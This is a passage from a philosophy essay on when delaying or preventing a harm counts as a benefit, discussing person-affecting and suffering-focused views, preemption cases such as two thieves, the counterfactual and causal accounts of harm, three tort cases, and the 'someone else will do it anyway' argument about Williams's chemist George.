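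A total view adds up everyone's welfare, whoever they are. On this view the postponement is worth 10,000 units, because it adds ten years of life for a population of 1,000.

Person-affecting views count a benefit only when it makes someone better off than they would otherwise have been. The strictest version counts only benefits to people who are already alive. Of the present residents, 900 gain ten years each and the other 100 gain five years on average, for a total of 9,500 years. The 500 years lived by the new children are excluded.

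Suffering-focused views give special weight to suffering, and the most extreme version counts nothing else. On that version, the engineers make things worse, because ten more years of life in the valley bring 1,000 units of suffering.

Now suppose that the gas causes a painful illness instead of death. Each person experiences one unit of suffering and then recovers fully. Births and deaths are the same no matter when the gas escapes.

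| View | Deadly gas held back ten years | Gas causing illness held back ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | +10,000 | 0 |
| Welfare of people alive now | +9,500 | +100 |
| Suffering only | −1,000 | 0 |

Postponement is worthless only where the table shows a gain of zero. The other column of illnesses shows a gain of 100 because 100 present residents die before the gas escapes, and the 100 children who fall ill in their place aren't counted. Leaving them out is hard to defend, since they would have been born in any case and are in the same position as the child injured by the time bomb. On a person-affecting view that counts everyone who will exist either way, the gain is also zero.

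The negative figure is even harder to accept, because the same calculation would make it wrong to save anyone whose remaining life contains any pain. On a milder view, which counts happiness but multiplies suffering by some weight, the delay would be good as long as the weight was below 11. McMahan describes another way to treat happiness and suffering unequally, in which happiness can compensate for suffering within a life even if the prospect of happiness is no reason to create that life. The valley's children would then count neither for nor against the delay, and the result would be close to the person-affecting view's 9,500.

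Some philosophers think the value of extra time can't be measured by adding up the happiness in it. According to Queen's University, Owen Clifton points out in a paper on human extinction that a large enough dystopia could contain more net happiness than a utopia, although failing to postpone extinction seems terrible only if we lose the utopia as a result. Another paper, *Unfinished Business*, develops the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's idea that early extinction would be unfortunate because it would leave important business unfinished. On that view, ten more years in the valley could be worth a great deal if the residents finished something important, and less if they only started it.

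### Letting people die now in order to save more later

Temporal neutrality can also count against preventing harm now. Moller (2006), in *Should we let people starve*, begins with the premise that preventing future deaths is as important as preventing present ones. He also assumes that for the foreseeable future there will be people in poor countries whom donations could save, that the real cost of saving them will fall as medicines and transport become cheaper, and that money can grow if invested. A donor who waits can therefore save more people, and either cheaper aid or investment growth would be enough on its own.

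Suppose it costs $5,000 to save a life today, so $100,000 saves 20 people. If the money earns 5% a year after inflation and the cost of saving a life falls by 2% a year, in fourteen years the donor will have about $198,000, enough to save about 52 people. Moller adds that waiting often benefits the donor too. Someone with a million dollars could buy a mansion that is likely to rise in value, live in it for thirty years and leave the proceeds to charity.

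*Discounting of Life-Saving and Other Nonmonetary Effects* states the problem in general form. If the ability to save lives doesn't decline too quickly, an analyst who doesn't discount future benefits will find that delaying a programme always improves it. The paper concludes that analysts should discount lives and money at the same rate. Moller keeps the neutral premise and asks whether we can accept what follows from it. He says he aims to explain the view, not vindicate it, and he does little to defend his empirical assumptions.

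He thinks non-consequentialists need to worry too. A rule such as "save a life when you can do so at little cost" doesn't specify when to act, and anyone who has decided to give a fixed sum to strangers seems to have a reason to give it where it will help most. People may favour their own relatives, but they usually have no closer relationship with present strangers than with future ones.

One objection is that the donor should then wait forever. Moller replies that easily preventable deaths may largely disappear within a few centuries, and that money held in trust for a thousand years may never reach anyone who needs it. He adds that donors may reasonably dislike risk and prefer saving 100 people for certain to a 50% chance of saving 201. He admits that these points may not settle the matter.

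Another objection is that people saved today will work, raise children and make their society less poor, so early help also benefits others. Moller accepts that this makes waiting more harmful, but says the benefits of waiting could still outweigh the harm. He also considers the effect uncertain and thinks it often doesn't apply to disaster relief in a society that is otherwise doing well.

A rough rule combines these objections. Let r be the yearly return on the money and c the yearly fall in the cost of saving a life. Let p be the yearly chance that the money will never help anyone, and g the yearly rate at which the benefits of an early rescue grow by spreading to others. When all four are small, waiting another year does more good as long as r + c is greater than p + g. With the 5% and 2% above, r + c is 7%, so the donor should wait if p + g is 4% and give now if it is 9%. Moller's argument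 establishes r + c better than p + g, and a donor who doesn't know g can't tell whether waiting would save more lives than giving now.

Moller suspects that most people resist for other reasons. Saving people who are dying now seems more urgent, and watching them die from a mansion seems cruel. He replies that treating present lives as more urgent would make it harder to explain why we should conserve resources for future generations. As for cruelty, he compares the donor to someone who leaves one drowning man to save two people drowning further down the road, which often seems permissible. The comparison suits a donor who invests every penny for the poor better than it suits one who is enjoying the mansion.

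### When to give up an interim gain for a lasting one

Suppose the plant owner faces a similar choice. He can either close now, knowing that a rival will replace him in five years, or keep operating and use the profits to campaign for a ban that would begin in five years. Over fifty years, closing prevents 5,000 illnesses and a successful campaign prevents 45,000. If earlier and later illnesses count equally, he should campaign if the chance of success is more than 11%. The people who would fall ill in the next five years might reasonably ask why they should be harmed to protect others later.

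Beard and Kaczmarek defend giving more weight to people who are alive now. The standard economic formula for discounting future consumption is r = δ + ηg, where r is the discount rate and g here is the rate of economic growth. The term η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people become richer, and δ is the pure time preference, the extra weight given to present wellbeing. Frank Ramsey, the mathematician and philosopher whose work gave rise to the formula, called such a preference ethically indefensible. Beard and Kaczmarek argue for a positive δ, but not on the grounds that present wellbeing is better in itself.

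Their central argument is about who can help. Miners are trapped in two shafts, A and B, joined by a narrow tunnel that people can travel only from A to B. Those in B can get help from either shaft, while those in A can get it only from the able-bodied miners in A. If every rescuer gave equal weight to everyone, the miners in B would receive more help overall. The rescuers in A should therefore care more about the people in A, although every life has equal value. Similarly, because time runs in one direction, people alive now can get help only from each other.

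Beard and Kaczmarek apply this to a choice between averting a small catastrophe soon and a larger one later. They say that probably only we can avert the earlier one, while future generations will have some chance of averting the later one themselves. Suppose the early catastrophe would kill 1,000 people and the late one 3,000. If there is a two-thirds chance that later people would avert the late one anyway, our averting it saves 1,000 lives in expectation, the same as averting the early one. This calculation doesn't depend on any preference for the present. Beard and Kaczmarek's preference is meant to go further, but they leave open what follows if we become confident that future people who could help will not.

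They also propose that present people should make sacrifices for the future only if the benefits exceed the costs by more than the long-term interest rate. By this test, investment growth alone wouldn't justify Moller's donor letting people die now, because it yields only the interest rate. He would have to rely on the falling cost of aid.

Beard and Kaczmarek say that a preference for present wellbeing greatly weakens the case for small improvements to the far future, but weakens the case for ensuring that there is a future at all by only a relatively small and unimportant amount. Survival therefore becomes more important compared with other long-term aims. Without such a preference, a loss of 0.01% of wellbeing in 100,000 years might outweigh the loss of half of all wellbeing today, because so many more people might be alive then. Many people who worry about human extinction reject any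 preference for the present because it seems to make the distant future negligible, a fear that Beard and Kaczmarek think is mistaken.

The claim about priorities is more convincing than the claim that the reduction is small. Beard and Kaczmarek note that if only people now alive mattered, the discount would follow ordinary human mortality, about 0.8% a year. At that rate, the whole future of a stable population is worth no more than 125 years of its present welfare, even if it lasts for a million years. That is still a lot to lose, but a tiny fraction of the undiscounted total. The discount also makes a delay proportionally more valuable. Postponing extinction by ten years secures 0.001% of an undiscounted million-year future, but nearly 8% of the discounted one.

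## Whether a waiting second cause cancels a harm or a benefit

A shorter delay is usually worth less, and sometimes a second cause leaves almost no delay. Suppose a thief takes a wallet containing $500 from a traveller. Another thief has been following her and would have taken it a moment later, but he sees that it is gone and walks away. Most people would say that the first thief harmed her, but the most popular theory of harm implies that he didn't.

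On that theory, the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Without the first theft, the second thief would have taken the wallet and the traveller would still have lost $500, so on this account the first thief did not harm her. The second thief did nothing to her, so nobody harmed her. The thieves' separate impacts therefore add up to none of her loss, whereas those of the owner and his bank added up to twice the benefit.

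Philosophers call this the preemption objection. Many still want to keep the account, partly because it explains how death can harm someone who feels nothing. Pitcovski and Peet (2022), in *Counterfactuals, indeterminacy, and value*, call it the only available account that can deal with harms of this kind, although they raise a different problem for it. They imagine Ruth, a driver who plans to choose a road at the next junction by tossing a coin. One road probably leads to treasure and the other to a gang that will enslave her, but she dies before she reaches the junction. Nothing settles how the coin would have landed, so her death is neither definitely a harm nor definitely a benefit. Pitcovski and Peet can accept that result, but they worry that, if physics is a matter of chance, nearly every event is indeterminate in the same way.

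The account also gives no definite figure for the harm of the first theft on the platform if the second thief would have tossed a coin to decide whether to steal. The theft still cost the traveller $250 in expectation, because without it she would have had a 50% chance of keeping her $500.

### Harm in one respect and harm overall

Hanna accepts that the first thief does no overall harm and tries to explain why this conclusion seems wrong. He distinguishes overall harm from pro tanto harm, which is harm in some respect. Life-saving surgery harms a patient in one respect, because the surgeon cuts her open, but benefits her overall. Similarly, the theft could harm the traveller in one respect without making her worse off overall.

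Hanna supports this with an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, in which Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. Bradley thinks the heart attack is clearly harmful. But he grants that if Batman had known he would die either way, he probably wouldn't have cared which one killed him, and shouldn't have. The traveller likewise has little reason to care which thief gets her wallet.

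It is hard to explain why the theft is harmful even in one respect. Hanna starts from the view that an event is pro tanto harmful if it is bad in itself, brings about something bad, or prevents something good. The first theft doesn't prevent the traveller from enjoying her $500, because she was about to lose it anyway. Hanna therefore adds that an event can be pro tanto harmful by belonging to a group of events that together do one of these things. His defence then depends on an account of how groups of events harm people.

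### Harm done by several events together

Parfit suggested such an account for his two gunmen, and Neil Feit has developed it. In *Plural harm*, Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023) set out a simple version before criticising it. A group of events harms someone if she would have been better off had none of them happened, and if this isn't true of any smaller group within it. The second requirement excludes irrelevant events, such as a blackbird singing nearby, which would otherwise count as part of the group that harms the gunmen's victim.

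The second theft never took place, so it can't belong to the group of events on the platform that together harm the traveller. But the second thief did decide to rob her. If he hadn't, and the first thief hadn't stolen from her, she would still have her $500. Removing only one of these two events would not have helped her. So the first theft and the second thief's decision together harm her, although neither does so alone.

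Petersson (2018), in *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities*, argues that the group makes no difference either. He imagines that two reviewers both recommend rejecting his paper, at a journal where one such recommendation is enough. Each would have recommended rejection whatever the other did, so if they hadn't both done so, one of them still would have, and the journal would still have rejected the paper. Anyone who says the pair harmed him has therefore given up the idea that harming someone means making a difference for the worse, which was the reason for adopting the counterfactual account.

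One could reply that if two unrelated events hadn't both happened, perhaps neither would have. Petersson says that the description of the case rules this out, since each reviewer would have gone ahead without the other. He seems right about what would have happened, but Feit's principle concerns a world with neither event, and Feit is free to choose that comparison. He needs a reason for choosing it, though, other than that it gives the answer he wants, and anyone who wants to say that the first thief harmed the traveller by himself could use the same comparison.

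Carlson and colleagues add that belonging to a harmful group is very different from doing harm. In one case, a man shoots someone dead, and a second man then shoots the body. The second man would have fired even if the first had not, so the two shots form a harmful group, although the second shot did nothing to the victim. In the platform case, the man with the wallet and the man who went home without it also both contribute to a harmful group, but the traveller surely has a complaint against only the man with the wallet.

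### Choosing a different comparison

Other philosophers keep a counterfactual test but change what it compares. They are mainly responding to a case by Alastair Norcross. An angry man chokes a philosopher, but would have dismembered him if he had not learned to manage his anger. On the counterfactual account the choking benefited the philosopher, which is hard to believe if the attacker could have left him alone.

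To solve this, Hanna treats free acts differently from mere events. A free act harms someone overall if that person would have been better off had the agent not freely performed any act of that type. The agent's most basic intention determines the type. Choking and dismembering are both attempts to hurt the philosopher, so we should compare the choking with a world in which the man doesn't try to hurt the philosopher. The solution works only if people who act freely could have acted otherwise, and Hanna says anyone who rejects this should keep the original account.

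Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, finds the idea of a basic intention obscure and offers a counterexample. Suppose that if the attacker hadn't meant to hurt the philosopher, he would have clubbed him with a baseball bat in the deluded belief that this would improve the philosopher's character. Hanna's test then implies that the choking did no harm. Immerman proposes a simpler test, on which an agent harms someone by leaving them worse off than if the agent had done nothing. On this test, the attacker harmed the philosopher whatever his other plans were.

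One drawback is that Bob, who adopts a dog and neglects it, seems only to have failed to benefit it. Immerman accepts this and replies that some failures to benefit are much worse than some harms. For example, letting a child drown is worse than stepping on a stranger's foot.

Both revisions deal with an agent who would otherwise have done something worse himself. The owner of the chemical plant can't escape blame for harm by saying that he would otherwise have run a dirtier one. But neither revision changes the verdict in the traveller's case, because the second thief would still have robbed her if the first had stolen nothing, or done nothing at all. Hanna says that his revised account gives the same verdict as the original when one person's free act preempts another's.

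Immerman discusses a murder with the same structure. Two rival gangs each order a member to kill a politician called Paul. The narrator, one of those members, kills him knowing that the other would otherwise do so. Immerman's account implies that this killing doesn't harm Paul. He defends this implication by comparing the murder with a failed rescue, in which someone pushes a pedestrian out of the path of one car and into the path of another, which kills her. The rescuer seems neither to have harmed nor benefited her, and Immerman doesn't see how the killer's case could be different.

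One possible explanation is that people judge harm partly by motive. Hanna notes that people more readily call an act harmful when it is wrong or badly intended. If so, the belief that the killer harmed Paul may really be a belief that the killer wronged him. That would help Immerman, but it would also weaken the objection that led him to revise the account, since the man who chokes the philosopher has bad intentions too.

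### Causes instead of counterfactuals

On a causal account, harming someone means causing them harm. The first thief plainly caused the loss of the wallet, so the account gives the answer most people expect. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2022) say in *Causal Accounts of Harming* that this view appears well equipped to handle the most important problems facing the competing counterfactual account.

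A causal account still needs a definition of harm. *What it means for an event to harm* uses the historical baseline, on which an event harms someone if it causes them to be worse off than before. The traveller had $500 before the theft and nothing after it, so the theft was a harm regardless of what the second thief would have done. The paper leaves open which theory of causation is correct and relies on common-sense judgments about causes. Those judgments are enough for the platform case, but when several firms supply one market or several plants share one river, common-sense judgments about which of them caused a particular illness are much less clear.

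The historical baseline also has trouble with losses of things people don't yet have. If a thief steals a $500 cheque from the post before it reaches the traveller, she is no poorer than she was the day before. If a doctor's mistake prevents a patient's full recovery, she may still be no worse off than when she arrived at the hospital. Most people would say both were harmed, and a defender of the baseline has to explain why.

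Bradley thinks the disagreements are a sign that we should, as Immerman reports it, "avoid appealing to the notion of harm at all in our moral theorizing". Someone who followed this advice could still describe the robbery fully. The first thief caused the loss, he meant to take what wasn't his, and the traveller would have lost the money anyway.

The proposal causes few problems when we want to know how much good a prevention does, because we can work that out by comparing welfare, without the word "harm". It causes more in other parts of ethics and law. We would have to replace John Stuart Mill's principle that people should be free to do as they like so long as they don't harm others, and any legal duty to pay for harm done. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024) pursue a causal definition partly because regulators need to decide when an autonomous system has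 harmed someone.

A less drastic option is to treat every claim about harm as relative to a stated alternative. The first theft is then harmful compared with no theft but harmless compared with the second theft. Immerman objects that on this view giving a needy person $100 is harmful compared with giving $200. The comparison is accurate, though it sounds odd, and people who use the word "harm" often leave the alternative unstated.

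### A guard who stops only the first thief

The robbery example also raises the question of whether a guard benefits the traveller by stopping only the first thief. Suppose the guard stops that thief at noon, and the second thief takes her wallet at one o'clock. In the meantime, she spends $200 of her money on a coat, which the second thief doesn't take.

On the counterfactual account, an event benefits someone if it leaves them better off than they would otherwise have been. The traveller would have lost all $500 at noon without the guard but instead lost $300 an hour later, so he benefited her by $200. If the second thief had struck a moment after the first, the benefit would have been almost zero. Hanna's and Immerman's revisions give the same figures when we apply them to benefits, because a guard who did nothing would have let the first thief take everything.

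A later theft doesn't reduce the benefit of preventing an earlier one if it would have happened either way. If the second thief wanted only the traveller's phone, and would have taken it whether or not she still had her wallet, the guard saved her the full $500. The same reasoning applies to a plant that a rival was going to build anyway.

On the historical baseline, the guard does not benefit the traveller in any version. She had $500 before he acted and $500 immediately afterwards, so he made her no better off. This would be true even if there were no second thief. If we apply this baseline to benefits in the same way as to harms, it implies that preventing a harm is a benefit only if the harm has already begun. Defenders of the historical baseline could treat benefits and harms differently, but they would then need a separate account of what the guard achieved.

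| Account | Harm if the first thief steals at noon | Benefit if the guard stops him |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual comparative, original or as revised by Hanna or Immerman | $200 | $200 |
| Causal, with a historical baseline | $500 | $0 |

Plural accounts have their own difficulty with benefits. Suppose two guards work the platform, and each stops one of the thieves. The traveller keeps her wallet, but would have lost it if either guard had stayed home. The simple version described above implies that each guard benefits her but the two together don't, because each guard individually already makes the difference. Carlson and colleagues make the equivalent point about harm, using a case where two people each inject a victim with a different substance, and the substances are poisonous only when mixed.

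Feit's fuller account avoids this by counting any collection of harmful groups as harmful too. But that leads to a contradiction if benefits follow the same rule. In another case from Carlson and colleagues, a man with a terrible headache takes two painkillers, which cure it but give him mild heartburn. Either pill alone would have cured it without the heartburn, and he would have taken each even without the other. Each pill harms him, since he would have been better off without it, so on Feit's account the two together harm him. But together they also benefit him, since without either he would still have the headache, and nothing can be both harmful and beneficial overall for the same person.

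A partial success also counts as a harm on the original counterfactual account if the same agent would otherwise have achieved more. Suppose that if the guard hadn't stopped the first thief himself, he would have called the police, who would have arrested both men. On that account, stopping the first thief harmed the traveller by $300. Immerman finds such results absurd. In his example, someone cheers up a sad friend with kind words but would otherwise have taken her out for a meal, which would have pleased her more. On Immerman's own account, the guard benefited the traveller because stopping one thief was better for the traveller than doing nothing.

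Comparing what the guard did with doing nothing explains why the traveller should thank him, and comparing it with calling the police explains what his superiors should tell him to do next time.

### Whether the second cause also excuses the first

If a guard's success in stopping one thief is worthless because a second thief would have robbed the victim anyway, it seems that the first thief could use the same reason to excuse robbing her.

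On the counterfactual account, the first half of this argument is correct. Let A be what happens if the first thief steals, and B what happens if he doesn't and the second thief steals later. The harm the first thief does by stealing and the benefit of stopping him are both the traveller's welfare in B minus her welfare in A, so they must be equal, whether the figure is $200, zero or the full $500. They can differ only if stopping him has different consequences from his not stealing, for example because the arrest frightens away the second thief.

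It is therefore inconsistent, when measuring counterfactual impact, to hold the plant's owner responsible for 1,000 illnesses a year while he operates but give him no credit for closing because a rival would take his place. If the rival would replace him at once and in full, the harm from operating and the benefit of closing are both zero. If the rival would need five years to build, both are 5,000 illnesses.

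The second half of the argument, from "he did no overall harm" to "he did nothing wrong", needs a further premise. Petersson discusses one that the philosopher Christopher Kutz calls the individual difference principle, which holds that people are accountable for a harm only if their actions made a difference to whether it occurred. Petersson rejects the principle but keeps the counterfactual account of harm. He thinks that accountability requires causal involvement and that someone can be causally involved in an outcome that would have happened anyway.

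He draws on a late proposal by David Lewis, who suggested looking at exactly how an event happened as well as whether it happened. If one reviewer had liked Petersson's paper, the journal would still have rejected it, but with a different letter. Similarly, if the first thief hadn't taken the traveller's wallet, another man would have taken it slightly later. These details make no difference to her welfare, but they give the first thief a connection to her loss that the second lacks. The first thief can be to blame for taking the wallet even if the theft left her no poorer than she would otherwise have been.

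If a waiting thief doesn't reduce the first thief's blame, he shouldn't reduce the praise the guard deserves for stopping a robbery. So harm and benefit are symmetric, as are blame and praise. A person can consistently believe that the guard achieved almost nothing but deserves thanks, and that the thief he stopped would have deserved punishment.

### Three court cases

Courts have to settle this question because they must decide how much to award in damages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* uses sixteen facts about liability in Anglo-American law to work out what the law means by a cause. Three decisions about competing causes suggest that no single account of harm fits them all.

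In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric Co.* (1932), a fourteen-year-old boy lost his balance on the girders of a bridge in New Hampshire. He grabbed one of the company's electric wires to save himself, and the current killed him. The state's supreme court allowed the case to go to a jury, but held that damages would depend on what would have happened without the current. If the boy would have fallen to his death, the company would owe only for any conscious suffering from the shock, because the life it took from him was too short to have monetary value. If he would have survived with serious injuries, the jury should base his lost earnings on what he could have earned with those injuries.

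The court applied the counterfactual account almost word for word. The fall was a waiting second cause, so the court subtracted whatever the boy would have lost in the fall anyway from the damages the company owed. It concluded that the company's negligence might have done him very little harm, not that the company had behaved properly.

The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, reached a different result in *Baker v Willoughby* (1970). A careless driver injured a man's leg, leaving him with a lasting disability. Three years later, before the man's claim came to trial, a robber shot him in the same leg and surgeons had to amputate it. The driver argued that he should pay only for the years before the shooting, because the injured leg was now gone. The Lords held that the driver had to pay for the continuing disability as if the shooting had never happened.

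Lord Reid reasoned that damages compensate a person for what he can no longer do or earn, not for the state of his leg. The shooting had restored none of the abilities the accident took away. Lord Pearson thought the alternative unfair. The robber had shot a man whose leg was already damaged, so he would be liable only for the additional loss. If the driver's liability ended on the day of the shooting, nobody would have to pay for the original disability after that.

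To illustrate the size of the gap with invented figures, suppose the man could earn £1,000 a year before the accident, £800 after it and £500 after the amputation. If the robber would have shot him even without the accident, then on the counterfactual account the driver's contribution after the shooting is zero and the robber's is £300, although the man is £500 a year worse off. On the historical baseline, the driver's contribution is £200 and the robber's is £300, which add up to the whole loss. *Baker* therefore fits a causal account with a historical baseline much better than the counterfactual one.

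In *Jobling v Associated Dairies* (1982), the later cause was a disease. In 1973, a butcher's shop manager slipped at work because of his employer's breach of duty, hurt his back, and lost about half of his earning capacity. In 1976, before the trial, doctors found that he had a spinal disease unrelated to the accident, which soon made him unable to work at all. The House of Lords held that the employer had to pay for lost earnings only up to the point when the disease would have ended his working life.

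The Lords reasoned that courts always reduce awards for future earnings to allow for ordinary misfortunes, such as illness, that might have stopped the victim working anyway. When one of those misfortunes has happened by the time of the trial, the court should use what it knows instead of guessing. Paying the manager for years in which he could not have worked would have left him better off than if he had never slipped. This counterfactual comparison is hard to reconcile with Lord Reid's reasoning in *Baker*, since the disease hadn't restored the manager's back any more than the robber had restored the leg. The Lords criticised Lord Reid's reasoning but did not overrule *Baker*.

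One way to keep both results is to say that a later wrongdoer doesn't reduce what the first one owes, but a later illness does. Neither account of harm supports this distinction, since the payments should stop in both cases on the counterfactual account and continue in both on the historical baseline. Lord Pearson's argument does support it, because two wrongdoers could otherwise each use the other to reduce what they owe, leaving the victim with part of the loss. The manager's disease doesn't raise this problem, because nobody would ever have owed him anything for it.

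By that reasoning, people whom the owner's waste made ill could claim full damages from him even if a rival was ready to poison the same river. But the reasoning concerns who should bear a loss that has already occurred. It doesn't increase the number of healthy years the owner would have added by closing.

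## The argument that someone else will do it anyway

The plant's owner prevents illness by stopping something he already does, but people can also prevent a harm by refusing to start. They often hear that refusing is pointless because someone else will do it anyway. The standard example is Williams's case of George, the chemist mentioned earlier, which God and the Good Life's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”* sets out for students. George has a new doctorate, poor health and small children, and he can't find a job. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George is opposed to chemical warfare. The older man isn't keen on it either, but he says that the research will go on whether or not George joins, and that the next candidate would pursue it with more zeal.

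If only outcomes matter, George should apparently accept. His family would be better off, and the weapons might even arrive a little later.

Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of a paper he published in 1975, discusses a scientist in the same position, along with British arms sales to South Africa under apartheid. He points out that if the excuse works for the scientist, it also seems to work for a hired killer or someone running a gas chamber at Bergen-Belsen, because someone else will always be willing to do those jobs. Most people wouldn't take the excuse seriously in those cases, but Glover thinks it is very hard to say what is wrong with it, particularly for anyone who believes that moral decisions should depend wholly or mainly on consequences. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, describes the same difficulty. Consequentialism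 condemns an act only if the act makes a difference, so it seems unable to condemn any of the acts that together bring about a disaster.

### Small effects and replaceable acts

People say "it makes no difference" in two different situations. Someone who leaves a heater on during a power shortage may lengthen the blackout by a hundredth of a second, which nobody will notice. George's research could have a very large effect, but it makes no difference only because another chemist would otherwise do much the same work. Venkatesh argues that philosophers have concentrated on tiny effects, and that their solutions fail when someone else would do the act anyway.

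In an example from Glover, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each takes one villager's lunch. A week later they return with moral doubts. Each bowl holds a hundred beans, and nobody would notice the loss of one, so this time each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry as before, but each bandit can say he made no noticeable difference to anyone. Glover answers with a principle of divisibility. If a harm is a matter of degree and a hundred such acts add up to a noticeable harm, each act does a hundredth of it.

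Other tiny effects depend on thresholds. Suppose a shop orders chickens in crates of 25. One purchase in 25 triggers an order for another crate and the rest have no effect, so each purchase adds one chicken on average. The philosopher Julia Nefsky doubts that every case has such thresholds. In her version of an example from Parfit, ten thousand people each have a pint of water to give to ten thousand thirsty men. One pint, shared equally, gives each man an extra drop, and she denies that any single drop could relieve his thirst. Her opponents reply that if no drop ever helps, it is hard to see how ten thousand drops can. Venkatesh takes no side in this dispute, because neither answer would help with George's case.

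The laboratory post does have a threshold, since the research goes ahead once somebody accepts. But in the case as described, somebody will accept even if George refuses. His acceptance therefore doesn't raise the probability of the research, so the expected harm it adds is zero, however harmful the research would be. Glover's principle doesn't help either, because it divides a harm among people who have all acted, and the other chemist hasn't acted yet.

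Doubt about whether the other chemist would take the job does not always restore the case against George taking it. Let the harm from George's research be 1, let p be the chance that someone replaces him if he refuses, and let z be the harm the replacement would do. By accepting, George adds 1 − pz to the expected harm. If p is 0.8 and the replacement would do equal harm, he adds 0.2. If the replacement is keener and would do 1.25 times as much harm, he adds nothing, and if the replacement would do even more harm than that, George reduces the expected harm by accepting. Venkatesh argues, without the algebra, that the chance that nobody else will take the job and the chance that someone worse will take it can cancel out.

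Such cases are common wherever firms compete. Venkatesh uses Iris Marion Young's analysis of the clothing industry, where many workers endure low pay, long hours and unsafe buildings. The small firms that employ them depend on exporters, who depend on multinational brands. A manufacturer who treated workers better would lose orders to a harsher rival, and a brand that paid its suppliers more would face the same problem. If competition is that fierce, every firm in the chain can truthfully say that the workers would be no better off if it behaved well. Young concludes that people have a responsibility to change the system together, and Venkatesh suspects that consequentialists will need a similarly political solution.

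### How completely others fill the gap

George's excuse depends on facts about the people who would replace him, and we are seldom given those facts in real cases. MacAskill (2013) gives a simple example of the reasoning in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*. Sophie could save ten lives a week by working for a charity, but charity jobs are competitive, and if she turned this one down, a slightly less efficient worker might save nine. By taking the job, she would then save only one more life a week. MacAskill applies the same reasoning to harmful work. If Sophie takes an engineering job at a petrochemical company and gives away much of her salary, the company probably emits no more carbon dioxide than it would have with another engineer, and her donations do good that the other engineer's salary would not.

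He doesn't extend this to what he calls reprehensible careers, such as working as a hit man or a concentration camp guard. He thinks a morally sensitive person could hardly bring herself to do such work, and that trying would damage her influence on others. There are also strong objections to these careers that don't depend on consequences.

The organisation 80,000 Hours used this argument in its early days and later apologised for how it had done so. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, it admits having sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact is typically near zero, and gives several reasons to doubt this: an employer may find nobody else at the same salary, the best candidate may be much better than the next, and the person who misses out will do something else. If there is a 30% chance that Sophie's charity would leave the post empty,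 she saves 3.7 lives a week in expectation (30% of ten plus 70% of one), nearly four times MacAskill's figure. George should also ask what the zealous chemist will do if he doesn't get the job, because George won't have slowed the research if the chemist joins another weapons laboratory.

The article is less helpful about how large the correction should be. It supposes that a person's true impact might be 50% of the apparent impact, but only to point out that half of a large harm is still a large harm. It mainly concludes that the effect of replacement is very uncertain, which is a reason against both assuming that replacement is complete and ignoring it.

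For goods sold on a market, how much of one producer's lost output others replace depends on how strongly supply and demand respond to price. When one oil producer stops, the price rises, other producers pump more, and buyers use less. Suppose a 1% rise in price makes other producers supply s% more and buyers consume d% less. If the producer that stops is small, the others replace a fraction s/(s + d) of its output. With invented values of 0.3 for s and 0.2 for d, they replace 60%, so leaving 100 barrels in the ground reduces world consumption by 40 barrels. The others replace everything only if buyers don't respond to the price at all, or if other producers can supply any amount at the old price.

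In 2014, Peter Erickson and Michael Lazarus used a model of this kind to study the Keystone XL pipeline, which would have carried oil from Canada to the United States. They estimated that each extra barrel produced would raise world consumption by 0.6 barrels. By the same reasoning, each barrel withheld would lower consumption by about 0.6 barrels, and other producers would supply the remaining 0.4. Such estimates depend heavily on s and d, which are hard to measure.

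In 2017, an American appeals court rejected a claim of complete substitution in *WildEarth Guardians v. Bureau of Land Management*. The federal Bureau of Land Management had approved four leases for about two billion tons of coal in Wyoming. It reasoned that if it refused, power stations would burn coal from elsewhere, so emissions would be about the same. The court held that the agency had no evidence for this and that the assumption contradicted basic principles of supply and demand. Withholding so much cheap coal would raise the price of coal, and some power companies would switch to other fuels. The court told the agency to redo its analysis but let the leases stand. It ruled only on whether the agency had justified its assumption, so it did not determine how much coal others would have supplied.

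### What a refusal can still change

Even if someone else takes the job at once, George's refusal may have other effects. Glover thinks these offer a more promising answer to the scientist than most. The scientist could look for socially useful research instead, which the other applicants might not do. Refusing on principle may also make weapons research slightly less respectable among his colleagues, whereas someone who merely failed to get the job wouldn't have that effect. And he could campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite.

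Accepting the job could also change the scientist. If he plans to work as slowly as he can without being sacked, he will have to deceive his employers every day, and Glover doubts that people can confine such a habit to one part of their lives. The scientist may also come to despise himself, even if he still believes his reasons were good, and Glover thinks people need some self-respect to behave morally at all.

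These effects can be too small to decide the matter. Glover imagines a scientist who has a large family and almost no chance of finding other work, and whom nobody in the profession listens to. His refusal would probably influence nobody, although a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell might influence many people.

Refusals can also build on one another in what Glover calls a spiral, where the number of people doing something affects how many others do it. A small party that wins more votes looks more electable and so attracts more voters, while a currency that people are selling loses the confidence of those who still hold it. Refusals among chemists could work in a similar way. Suppose three others might take George's post and each has a 75% chance of accepting. The chance that at least one accepts is about 98%. If weapons work becomes disreputable enough to cut each chemist's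 chance of accepting to 25%, the chance that at least one accepts falls to about 58%. A single refusal will rarely change attitudes that much, but each may make the next a little easier.

### Reasons that don't depend on making a difference

Williams thought these calculations miss the point. His half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, the 1973 book in which George appears, argues that people build their lives around commitments, such as a cause or an institution. A utilitarian must treat his own commitment as one source of satisfaction among many, and abandon it whenever other people's plans have made that the best option. George would have to work on weapons he opposes because a keener chemist would otherwise take the job. Williams calls this "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity". He doesn't mean that George would feel terrible, since a utilitarian could add that to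 the calculation. Williams thinks anyone who accepts this way of looking at a commitment has already conceded the argument to the utilitarian.

In Williams's companion case, Jim meets a captain who is about to shoot twenty villagers. If Jim shoots one, the captain will release the rest. Williams supposes that utilitarians are probably right about Jim but wrong about George. He thinks both cases require us to take seriously the difference between what I do and what someone else does because of what I do, though he leaves open why it should matter less in Jim's case.

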